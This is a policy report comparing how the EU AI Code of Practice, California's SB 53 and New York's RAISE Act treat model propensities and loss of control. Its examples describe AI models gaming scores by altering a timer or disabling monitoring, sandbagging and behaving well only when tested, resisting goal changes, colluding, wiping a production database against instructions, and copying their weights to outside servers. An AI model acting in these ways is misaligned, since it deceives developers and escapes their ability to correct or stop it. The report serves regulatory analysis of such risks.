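# How the EU AI Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat model propensities

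## The three instruments, and how a propensity differs from a capability

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are sets of rules for developers of the most capable AI models. Under each, a developer documents how it manages severe risks from its models, discloses part of that work, and reports certain incidents to a government body. This report compares how they treat propensities, meaning what models tend to do, and in particular whether models evade human control or deceive their developers. Much of the debate over such rules has instead concerned capabilities, meaning what models can do, such as whether one could help a terrorist make a pathogen. The Code lists such propensities by name as a source of risk, while the two state laws cover them mainly through definitions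 of harms and incidents.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

Suppose testers ask a model for a program that encrypts a stranger's files and demands payment, and after some coaxing it writes one that works. The model then has the capability to write such malware, because it can do so when people set it up and prompt it to do its best. Its propensity is what it tends to do in given circumstances. If it writes malware in two of every 100,000 sessions where the user wanted help with a spreadsheet, that rate describes its propensity. A model that can only produce text in a chat window can't launch the malware it writes, but it could if it ran as an agent with a command line and an open internet connection. Those tools and permissions are its affordances, the things its surroundings let it do.

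A model can cause damage on its own initiative only if capability, propensity and access are all present. When a criminal uses the model, the criminal supplies the intent, so capability and access may be enough. Even then, the model's readiness to comply is a propensity, which is why developers train models to refuse. The three also need different remedies. An engineer can remove network access in minutes, but changing a propensity usually requires more training, and it may remain unclear whether the change holds in situations that nobody tested.

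Testers who measure a capability look for the model's best performance, because they want to know the most that a determined user could get out of it. They give it good tools, write careful prompts, sometimes train away its refusals, and let it try many times. A model that succeeds in only 5% of independent attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. One success shows that the capability exists, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

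Testers can't measure a model's propensity to write malware by coaching it to do so, because the result would only show how it responds to coaching. They need to give it tasks like those real users set, with the ordinary safeguards and the tools it will have in use, and count how often the behaviour appears. The measured rate depends on those conditions, and rare behaviour takes many trials to find. If a behaviour appears in none of n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is roughly 3/n. A thousand trials without the behaviour are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 incidents a day across a million daily sessions.

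A model that behaves strategically can also distort capability and propensity tests in different ways. Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance, makes a capability look smaller than it is. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, is the bigger worry for propensities, because if a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the results will understate how often it misbehaves.

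### The EU: binding duties and a voluntary code

All three instruments decide whom they cover largely by the size of a training run, a rough proxy for capability, and a model's behaviour plays no part. The EU's threshold is the lowest. The AI Act, the 2024 regulation on which the Code rests, sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. The Act presumes that risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), though the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* says the threshold is under review. Under Article 2, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether they are based inside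 or outside the Union.

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, "including their sources". The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article is binding but short, and it does not use the word "propensity".

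The detail comes from the Code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (here "the Code") concerns only systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary. Article 55(2) lets a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, is available. A provider that does not sign is not bound by the Code's list of propensities as such, but it must still assess systemic risks and their sources, and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

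Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI were on the Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to propensities. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents and information under Article 91, access and evaluate a model under Article 92, and request corrective measures under Article 93, up to withdrawing the model from the market. The European Commission's *Article 101* page puts the maximum fine for an intentional or negligent infringement at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever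 is higher. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply.

When the Commission sets a fine, it must also take into account any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. This is presumably meant to favour signatories, but the article leaves open whether commitments lower or raise a fine, and they might count against a company that signed and then ignored them.

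The EU amended the Act a week before those powers began. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that depends on what a system is used for, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay does not apply to general-purpose models, and the regulation left Article 55 and the fines in Article 101 unchanged.

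The Omnibus changed the Code's legal standing. Under the earlier Article 56(6), as artificialintelligenceact.eu records it, the Commission could formally approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". The Omnibus removed that power, and the Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. Recital 41 describes codes as having "limited legal effect" and rules out a presumption of conformity, so following the Code is only evidence of compliance with Article 55. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code although the approval procedure is gone, and recital 41 cites Article 54(2) for the right to rely on codes, where the drafters almost certainly meant 55(2).

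The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The same office will therefore usually supervise both a developer's model and the assistant the developer sells based on it. But the new inspection powers in Articles 75a to 75d concern the systems, and the Commission still relies on Articles 91 to 93 for the model itself.

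### California: SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. SB 53 is a statute, listed in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) as Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025, and it binds every company covered by its definitions, whether or not the company signs up to it.

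There are two tiers of company. A frontier developer is one that has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, and the heavier duties fall on this second group. According to the digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a large developer must publish a frontier framework, its written account of how it assesses and manages severe risks. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. ("Catastrophic risk" is the statute's own term, for mass casualties or very large damage through listed kinds of model involvement.)

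The thresholds leave gaps. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under Article 55 in Europe but under neither state law. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained a model with 10^27 operations would be a frontier developer in California but would not fall in the heavier tier. The Legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

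California's Attorney General enforces SB 53. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the law's maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum penalty for a company with €20 billion in turnover would be €600 million.

The larger difference may be in how a regulator would learn of a violation. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The group was arguing against SB 53 as a national model, so it had reason to put the point strongly, but SB 53 has no counterpart to the Commission's power to obtain a model and test it. This is a weakness for propensities because outsiders who use a product will often notice a dangerous capability, whereas a habit of misleading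 the developer during internal work leaves evidence mostly in the developer's own logs. SB 53's whistleblower protections partly address this problem.

### New York: the RAISE Act, twice written

Readers need to check which version of the RAISE Act a source describes. The legislature passed the first version in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes that version as covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, with no revenue test. Civil penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

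Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to change it. In her signing memorandum, she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). For about three months, therefore, nobody expected the statute on the books to apply. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), published on 2 January, analysed the promised amendments instead of the enacted text.

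Lawmakers introduced those amendments on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed them on 11 March, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They replaced the compute-cost test with California's two tiers. The threshold for a frontier developer is 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer must also have revenue above $500 million. The amendments also lowered penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which Morrison Foerster presents as a move towards California's cap. The law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a Californian company with New York customers should expect to have to comply with both states' laws.

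The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended RAISE Act closely tracks SB 53 but diverges in a few important ways. One difference is that, while the Attorney General can seek the civil penalties, the Act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, what Davis Wright Tremaine calls broad rulemaking and enforcement authority. The department's rules could eventually spell out matters that the statute leaves general, possibly including the testing of propensities.

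The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* confirms. As of early December 2026 it is not yet in force, so no event in 2026 can have triggered a duty under it.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Federal law could still pre-empt both state laws, because valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. So far Congress has passed nothing that would do this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

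The administration then tried other ways to limit state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the Attorney General to set up a litigation task force solely to challenge those laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from any state whose AI laws counted as "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be pre-empted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that neither the president nor the commission has authority to pre-empt state law.

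The group seems to be right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. But an order can send government lawyers to court, and the pressure of a lawsuit can lead a state to change its law before a judge rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a lighter, notice-based law in May 2026, before any court had decided the suits by xAI and the Justice Department. The law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned in January that the RAISE Act could also face a Justice Department challenge.

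The more serious prospect is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a draft they circulated in June would have pre-empted state laws for three years. The Act covers developers of models above 10^26 operations, and its Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Two of those three subjects make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

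Industry wants a single set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue that depends on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption. But on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a rewritten bill with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one and keep those that are more protective. The full text was still unpublished at the end of November, and a Democratic majority takes over the House in January, so the RAISE Act will very probably take effect on schedule with no federal statute overriding it.

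If the floor becomes law, someone will have to decide which state rules count as "more protective". That could be awkward for propensities, because one law might name more kinds of model behaviour while another requires developers to report fewer kinds but at a much lower level of harm.

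## Propensity as a named source of risk

Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists things that can give rise to systemic risk: 14 capabilities, ten propensities, and 13 affordances and other circumstances, such as the number of users and the level of human oversight. The final text, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". None of the ten propensities comes with a test or threshold, and some would be much easier to measure than others.

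### The ten propensities

Testers can count a few of the listed behaviours. One entry covers a tendency to "hallucinate" (to state invented things as fact), to produce misinformation or to obscure sources. Testers could ask a model 10,000 questions with known answers and count how many it answers confidently but wrongly. For discriminatory bias, they could submit pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare how often the model recommends each applicant. For lack of performance reliability, they could give the model the same task many times and count the failures. The rates depend on the questions and tasks, but two teams using the same set should get similar numbers.

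Resistance to goal modification means that a model tries to keep its current objective when someone tries to change it. Testers could change an agent's instructions halfway through a job and count how often it keeps following the old ones. The Code lists only "harmful" resistance, presumably because some resistance is desirable. For example, a bank's assistant should refuse when a stranger tells it to forget the bank's rules. The same entry includes "goal-pursuing", which describes every working agent, so a developer would learn nothing about danger from a rate near 100%. It also includes "power-seeking", usually understood as gathering more resources, access or influence than a task needs. Testers can count unnecessary requests for administrator rights, but these are only one form of power-seeking, and a merely cautious model might make them too.

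"Colluding" with other AI systems could mean, for example, that a model reviewing code lets a flaw through because a copy of itself wrote the code. Mis-coordination can happen without such cooperation. For example, two warehouse robots might each wait for the other to move and block an aisle all night. How often either behaviour occurs depends on which models are interacting, so a developer that tests its model alone won't observe it, and results from tests with one other model may not hold with another.

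A model has no legal duties of its own, so the Code defines lawlessness as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in the same position would have, or to other people's legally protected interests. For example, a human employee who logged into a competitor's database with a leaked password to find sales leads would probably be committing a crime. Testers could count how often an agent does this, or commits any other specified offence. They could not produce a single rate of lawlessness, because "reasonable regard" calls for a legal judgement in each case and the duties vary between the EU's 27 member states.

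The remaining three entries are too vague to measure as written, so a developer would first have to break each into specific behaviours. Misalignment with human intent doesn't specify whose intent matters. A model that refuses to write malware, for example, goes against the user's intent but follows the developer's. The Code's one example of misalignment with human values is disregard for fundamental rights, which narrows the meaning somewhat. The last entry, a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, "e.g. to manipulate or deceive", overlaps with most of the list.

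### Deception as a capability

The Code's division between capabilities and propensities is debatable, especially for deception. Its list of capabilities includes a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, to evade human oversight, and to know whether it is being evaluated. Its list of propensities has no entry for evading oversight and includes deception only as an example of harmful use.

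A reasonable argument for this is that evading oversight takes skill, since a model must work out what a monitor checks and then act without setting it off. If a model can't evade oversight even with coaching, its developer has less need to know how often it would try. But a developer that followed the headings literally could show that its model can mislead its overseers and never measure how often it does so without being asked.

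The Code's glossary does not fit this classification well, because it defines deception as conduct. It describes deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", and one of its examples is a model that detects a test and underperforms. "Systematically" implies repetition, so the natural way to establish deception is to count instances. The definition is broader than the everyday word because it does not require the model to intend to deceive.

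Some other entries could also fit in a different category. Unreliability counts as a propensity, but a model that gets long division wrong 5% of the time seems to lack a skill more than to have an inclination. Autonomy appears both as a capability and as an affordance, under the level of human oversight.

Which list an item appears on matters little when developers identify risks, because they draw on all three lists. It matters more under Measure 4.1, which governs how developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and "may additionally incorporate" propensities. Listing deception as a capability therefore has the advantage that a developer can base a mandatory tier on it, although that tier would describe how well the model can deceive and not how often it does.

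### What the listing does in law

A signatory must consider the listed propensities when it identifies risks, but being listed does not make a propensity a regulated risk in its own right. Commitment 2 sets out the procedure. Suppose, for example, that 40 electricity producers use agents built on one developer's model to bid in a power market, and the developer has to decide what to do about collusion.

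Under Measure 2.1, the developer lists the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include economic security, so coordinated price rises belong on the list. The developer then analyses the nature and sources of each risk. For price rises, it should consider the model's propensity to collude, its capability for long-term planning and the number of businesses using it.

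The developer next decides whether the risk is systemic, meaning that it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. If it is, Measure 2.2 requires the developer to write scenarios in which the harm happens, such as one where the agents hold back supply on a cold evening and prices triple. The developer must then analyse the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If the developer concludes that the risk is not systemic, Commitment 2 requires nothing further on it.

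Every signatory to the Code of Practice must treat four risks as systemic. One is loss of control, and its definition mentions misalignment, deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking as possible causes, so those propensities come up in every signatory's assessment. Collusion, lawlessness and hallucination may be left out if the developer decides that the risks they contribute to are not systemic.

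A signatory would break the Code by leaving propensities out of its analysis, but not merely because its model colludes. It must keep records of its process and key decisions to show the AI Office on request. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive set that is also the minimum, so a signatory could not easily treat the ten entries as mere illustrations. Measure 5.1, for example, mentions an undesirable propensity that Appendix 1.3 omits, "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", meaning written reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

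### From Recital 110 to the final list

The list grew out of Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles. According to the recital, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and are influenced by misuse, "model reliability, model fairness and model security", autonomy and access to tools. It also refers to unintended control problems related to alignment with human intent. The recital does not use the word "propensity", but the Code's list includes propensities derived from its references to reliability, fairness and alignment.

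The independent experts who wrote the Code published their first draft on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The draft listed seven "dangerous model propensities", including a tendency to deceive, and also listed deception as a dangerous capability. It was stricter than the final Code on one point, because it would have required developers to sort dangerous propensities, as well as dangerous capabilities, into tiers of severity, with at least one tier that was intolerable without safeguards.

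The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, released on 19 December 2024, removed the word "dangerous". It explained that capabilities "are not risks in themselves" but belong in the analysis of risk. It added lawlessness and mis-coordination to the propensities, removed deception from the capabilities, and put quotation marks around "deceive", perhaps to avoid implying that a model has intentions. Developers no longer had to grade each propensity, because the tiers now applied to each systemic risk and could be defined by capabilities, harmful scenarios or expected harm.

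The second draft also proposed performance indicators, such as the percentage of identified risks with an "unacceptable" tier, for which the target was 100%. Such indicators measure whether a developer has completed its paperwork. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped them, which probably made little difference to the treatment of propensities.

The final version again listed deception as a capability, along with evading oversight, and mentioned the "tendency to deceive" only as an example instead of a separate entry. It also split misalignment into misalignment with intent and misalignment with values, and added "harmful" before "resistance to goal modification". In the second draft, developers were to consider propensities when analysing risks they had already identified, but in the final text propensities help determine which risks they identify. Propensities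 therefore matter earlier in the process, though they have less consequence than they did under the first draft's tiers.

The best-known outside objection was to the whole taxonomy. In *EU AI Act: Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments*, Hugging Face argued that risks better grounded in recent evidence would probably be under-resourced. It also warned against handling them with an "entirely model-level context-agnostic approach" and recommended that the drafters reconsider.

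The criticism about context is weaker against the final text, which lists the vulnerability of the affected environment and the number of users among its sources of risk. The worry about neglected risks looks better founded. The second draft required every signatory to include large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk, and described it as arising "from model propensities". That risk is no longer mandatory in the final Code. Discriminatory bias remains on the list of propensities, but each developer now has to decide whether the resulting risk is systemic.

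### How the state laws describe conduct

Neither state law uses the word "propensity". SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and the amended RAISE Act (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) instead describe what a model does. Both define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain acts without meaningful human oversight, or evades "the control of its frontier developer or user". The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

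The state laws' category of acts without oversight covers cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Like the Code's definition of lawlessness, this compares the model with an imaginary person. The state laws list a few crimes, while the Code refers to legal duties in general. The list is easier to apply, but murder and theft depend on a person's state of mind, and neither state law explains how to apply that requirement to a model.

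Both laws also describe conduct in their definitions of a critical safety incident, which a developer must report to the state. The definitions include, under certain conditions, a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.

The duties to assess risk are worded more in terms of capabilities. A large developer's framework must set out how it decides whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The legislative findings in SB 53 even treat loss of control as something a model's capabilities could cause. An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but late amendments merged that definition into the definition of catastrophic risk, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The framework duties refer to behaviour most clearly at the end, where they require developers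 to address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use.

Propensity still matters under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both require a catastrophic risk to be "foreseeable and material". To judge whether it is foreseeable that a model will evade control, a developer needs some idea of how likely the model is to try. But the developer has to infer this need from the definition of risk, whereas the Code lists the behaviour explicitly for its signatories.

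### Invented facts, flattery and gamed scores

Three hypothetical cases show how much the wording matters. In the first, hospitals ask a model 400,000 questions a day about drug doses, and it makes up the answer to one in 20,000, or 20 a day. The Code lists hallucination as a propensity and public health as a type of risk, so the developer should consider the problem. The text still allows the developer to argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models, since weaker ones also invent facts, perhaps more often. It also allows the AI Office to answer that hospitals rely on this model only because it is so capable.

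Under the state laws, the hospital case would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, even if one faulty update killed 60 patients. The model did not help with a weapon or evade anyone's control, and carelessly misstating a dose is not murder or assault.

The Code's list does not name flattery of users, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a model praises a business plan when the user claims to have written it, but criticises the same plan when the user attributes it to a rival. Testers could run 1,000 such pairs of prompts and count how often the verdict changes. If the praise regularly leaves users with an inflated opinion of their plans, it meets the glossary's definition of deception, which does not require intent. It could also count as misinformation. The developer would then have to assess whether the effect is large enough to be systemic. The Code mentions public mental health,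 which suggests that the effect could be systemic for a model with hundreds of millions of users. Neither state law covers flattery as such.

The last case is a model that games the scoring of a test. A developer asks it to make a program run faster, and the model alters the timer so that the program only appears faster. This is a clear example of misalignment with human intent, because the developer wanted the program to actually run faster. Testers can measure how often this happens by comparing reported times with real ones. If the developer believes the false reading and the behaviour recurs, it also fits the Code's definition of deception. In a safety evaluation, it would also undermine oversight, because the developer would be relying on a false result.

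Under the state laws, much depends on what the model tampered with. Altering a timer on a practice problem has no plausible connection to 50 deaths. But if the model disabled a monitoring program to get a better score, the developer's framework should cover this as circumvention of oversight, provided the developer judges that it could contribute to a catastrophic risk.

### Whether naming propensities helps

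The main argument for naming propensities is that it draws attention to them. A company that looks only for dangerous capabilities can find that a model is able to write malware without testing how readily it does so or whether it ever does so unprompted. The list gives the company's risk staff a reason to run those tests and gives the AI Office specific questions to ask them. It also helps clarify the binding duty in Article 55 to assess the "sources" of systemic risk. The list may have influence outside Europe as well. The Georgetown research centre CSET suggests that the chapter may indicate the norms that shape global expectations for frontier AI.

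One objection is that listing propensities without a metric may not change what developers do. A developer could write a paragraph on each of the ten propensities, conclude that none is worrying, and release the model as planned. The drafting history supports this objection, since the experts first proposed requiring developers to grade dangerous propensities but ended up only permitting them to take propensities into account.

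Leaving a numerical limit out of the Code is reasonable, however, because a limit of one hallucination per 1,000 answers would mean little unless the Code also specified the questions, and developers could then train their models on those questions. Letting developers leave propensities out of their own risk tiers is harder to justify. A developer could choose a behaviour, describe the test conditions and set its own limit, as it already must for capabilities, and revise the limit as the tests improve.

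One provision of the Code, Measure 1.3, makes a change in behaviour matter even without a fixed limit. It requires signatories to reassess their framework if they have reasonable grounds to believe its adequacy has been materially undermined, and the examples include a model that has developed "materially changed capabilities and/or propensities". A developer can recognise such a change only if it measured the behaviour beforehand.

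## Loss of control as a category of harm

Loss of control is one of the four "specified" systemic risks in Appendix 1.4 that every signatory of the Code must assess. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls these four a mandatory floor, to which signatories add any other systemic risks they find. The definitions of the other three all begin with "enabling", so they mostly describe people doing harm with a model's help, whereas loss of control is defined by the relationship between a model and the people in charge of it.

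SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not make loss of control its own category of harm. Their definitions of catastrophic risk refer to a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, and their lists of reportable incidents include "loss of control" without defining it.

### The Code: an ability that people lose

Under the Code, loss of control covers risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Such risks "may emerge" from misalignment, deception and the other causes listed in the definition. The word "may" means that a risk can qualify without the model having any particular disposition. The definition also doesn't mention injury or damage.

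The three verbs set different standards. Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop. If it keeps approving refunds above its limit, people can't reliably direct it. If retraining doesn't stop this, they can't reliably modify it, and if it goes on paying customers after engineers end its session, they can't reliably shut it down. Losing any one of these abilities counts as loss of control. The ability to direct a model is the easiest to lose, because every current model sometimes fails to follow instructions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says that on this wording loss of control arguably happens already, for example when a model cheats to get a high score on a test. It also mentions a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions not to change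 anything.

The Code does let signatories exclude trivial disobedience. Under Recital 9, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories should resolve doubts about Appendix 1 by considering the probability and severity of harm and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Severity therefore matters, but the recital sets no numerical threshold for it. A signatory could reasonably ignore an agent that uses the wrong font, but it would be harder to justify ignoring one that deletes databases, since thousands of businesses might run the same agent.

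### The state laws: evasion and mass harm

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists evading control as one of three ways a model can create catastrophic risk. The other two are helping with weapons of mass destruction and committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight. For all three, the threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, and the developer's work with the model need only "materially contribute" to that harm.

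SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form and from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The federal exclusion would arguably cover loss of control over a model during a lawful military operation.

SB 53 thus combines conduct by the model with a realistic prospect of a very bad outcome. A single evasion is enough, so the model need not have a lasting disposition to evade. The single-incident condition is poorly suited to propensities, because every copy of a model shares the same tendencies. If 1,000 copies each stole $2 million from a different company, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. The Attorney General could argue that the thefts were one incident,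 and the developer could dispute that.

The amended RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), repeats California's definition almost word for word. It also states that a loss in the value of equity, such as a collapse in a company's share price, is not property damage. New York's legislative findings warn of catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but omit California's statement that these could come from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", including loss of control.

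### New York's earlier "critical harm"

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) used the term "critical harm" instead, and the two definitions differ on almost every element. Governor Hochul signed this version in December 2025 and then replaced it.

| | "Critical harm" (2025 bill) | "Catastrophic risk" (amended Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 |
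| Financial threshold | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| Single incident | Not required | Required |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Creation or use of one | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one |
| Acts without human involvement | Any penal-law crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
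| Evading control | Not a separate route | A separate route |

Under the 2025 bill, an agent that deliberately burned down a $2 billion chip factory would have caused critical harm, because arson is a crime of intent. The amended Act doesn't list arson, so it would cover the fire only if the agent had also evaded control or carried out a cyberattack. The amended Act is broader in other cases. If an agent evaded its developer's control and caused a blackout that killed 60 people, the amended Act would cover it even if the agent did nothing that would be a crime if a human did it. The 2025 bill would not have covered the blackout, both because too few people died and because there was no crime.

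The 2025 bill mentioned evasion only in its testing requirements. A developer had to describe how it would test whether a model could evade control in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The definition mattered more then, because the bill prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act has no such prohibition, so its definition mainly determines what developers must write about and report.

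### Whether an accident counts

Suppose a software update breaks the connection operators use to send stop commands to an agent running the pumps at a chemical plant. The agent has no tendency to resist the commands, but they never reach it, and the resulting leak kills 60 people.

This fits the Code's definition, because people lost the ability to shut the model down. The accident also meets the state laws' threshold for deaths, but "evading" is an odd word for not receiving a message. Nobody would say that a train with failed brakes evaded its driver. The accident probably doesn't qualify under the provisions on crimes either, since the agent did nothing resembling murder or assault. On the most natural reading, then, it is not a catastrophic risk under either state law. California's Attorney General could reply that the Legislature's findings list loss of control among the dangers from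 malicious uses and malfunctions, which suggests that the Legislature meant to include accidents. Findings don't override a definition, but courts may consult them when a word is ambiguous. New York's Attorney General would have no such passage to cite.

Researchers generally count accidents as loss of control. Stix and colleagues treat misalignment and "pure malfunctions" as separate triggers, and expect malfunctions to continue even if researchers solve alignment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says that control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. This includes models that are merely unpredictable, although the paper's review leaves them out and concentrates on power-seeking.

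Records of past incidents also suggest that people have more often lacked a means of stopping an AI system than faced one that resisted. For *The Law of Stop*, a law article, Perez (2026) had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. Only two involved a system resisting interruption. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. In 35 incidents, an autonomous system could in principle have been stopped, but the means or the authority to do so was missing. In 30 of those, the technology was missing. The incidents mostly involved vehicles and robots, and the public database Perez used omits unreported incidents, including most of what happens inside AI companies. The proportions may therefore be a poor guide to frontier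 models.

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, also describes "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions to AI because they trust the system or because their competitors are doing the same. A power company might keep an off switch for its grid-management model after dismissing everyone who could run the grid by hand. The Code's definition could cover this if "ability" means practical ability. The state definitions almost certainly don't, because the model isn't evading anyone's control and growing dependence is not a single incident.

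Tests of a model's propensities would not reveal the broken connection at the chemical plant or the power company's dependence. A developer whose model obeys all 10,000 shutdown commands in a test might still have a loss-of-control problem under the Code.

### A model copies itself to an outside server

In the first hypothetical case, a model copies its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, to a server outside the company. The developer can delete the original but can't reliably modify or shut down the copy, so the event fits the Code's definition even though it causes no harm. The glossary's term for this kind of copying is "(self-)exfiltration". The event fits the definition less well if the server belongs to an account that the developer rents and can wipe in a minute, because the developer can still shut the copy down.

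Under the state laws, the model has evaded its developer's control in the ordinary sense of the words. The definition could apply even if no one has been injured, but it requires a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the thresholds. Whether it applies depends more on what the model could do after escaping than on its tendency to escape. A copy on a server without the chips to run it would probably pose no such risk, while a running copy that is good at hacking might.

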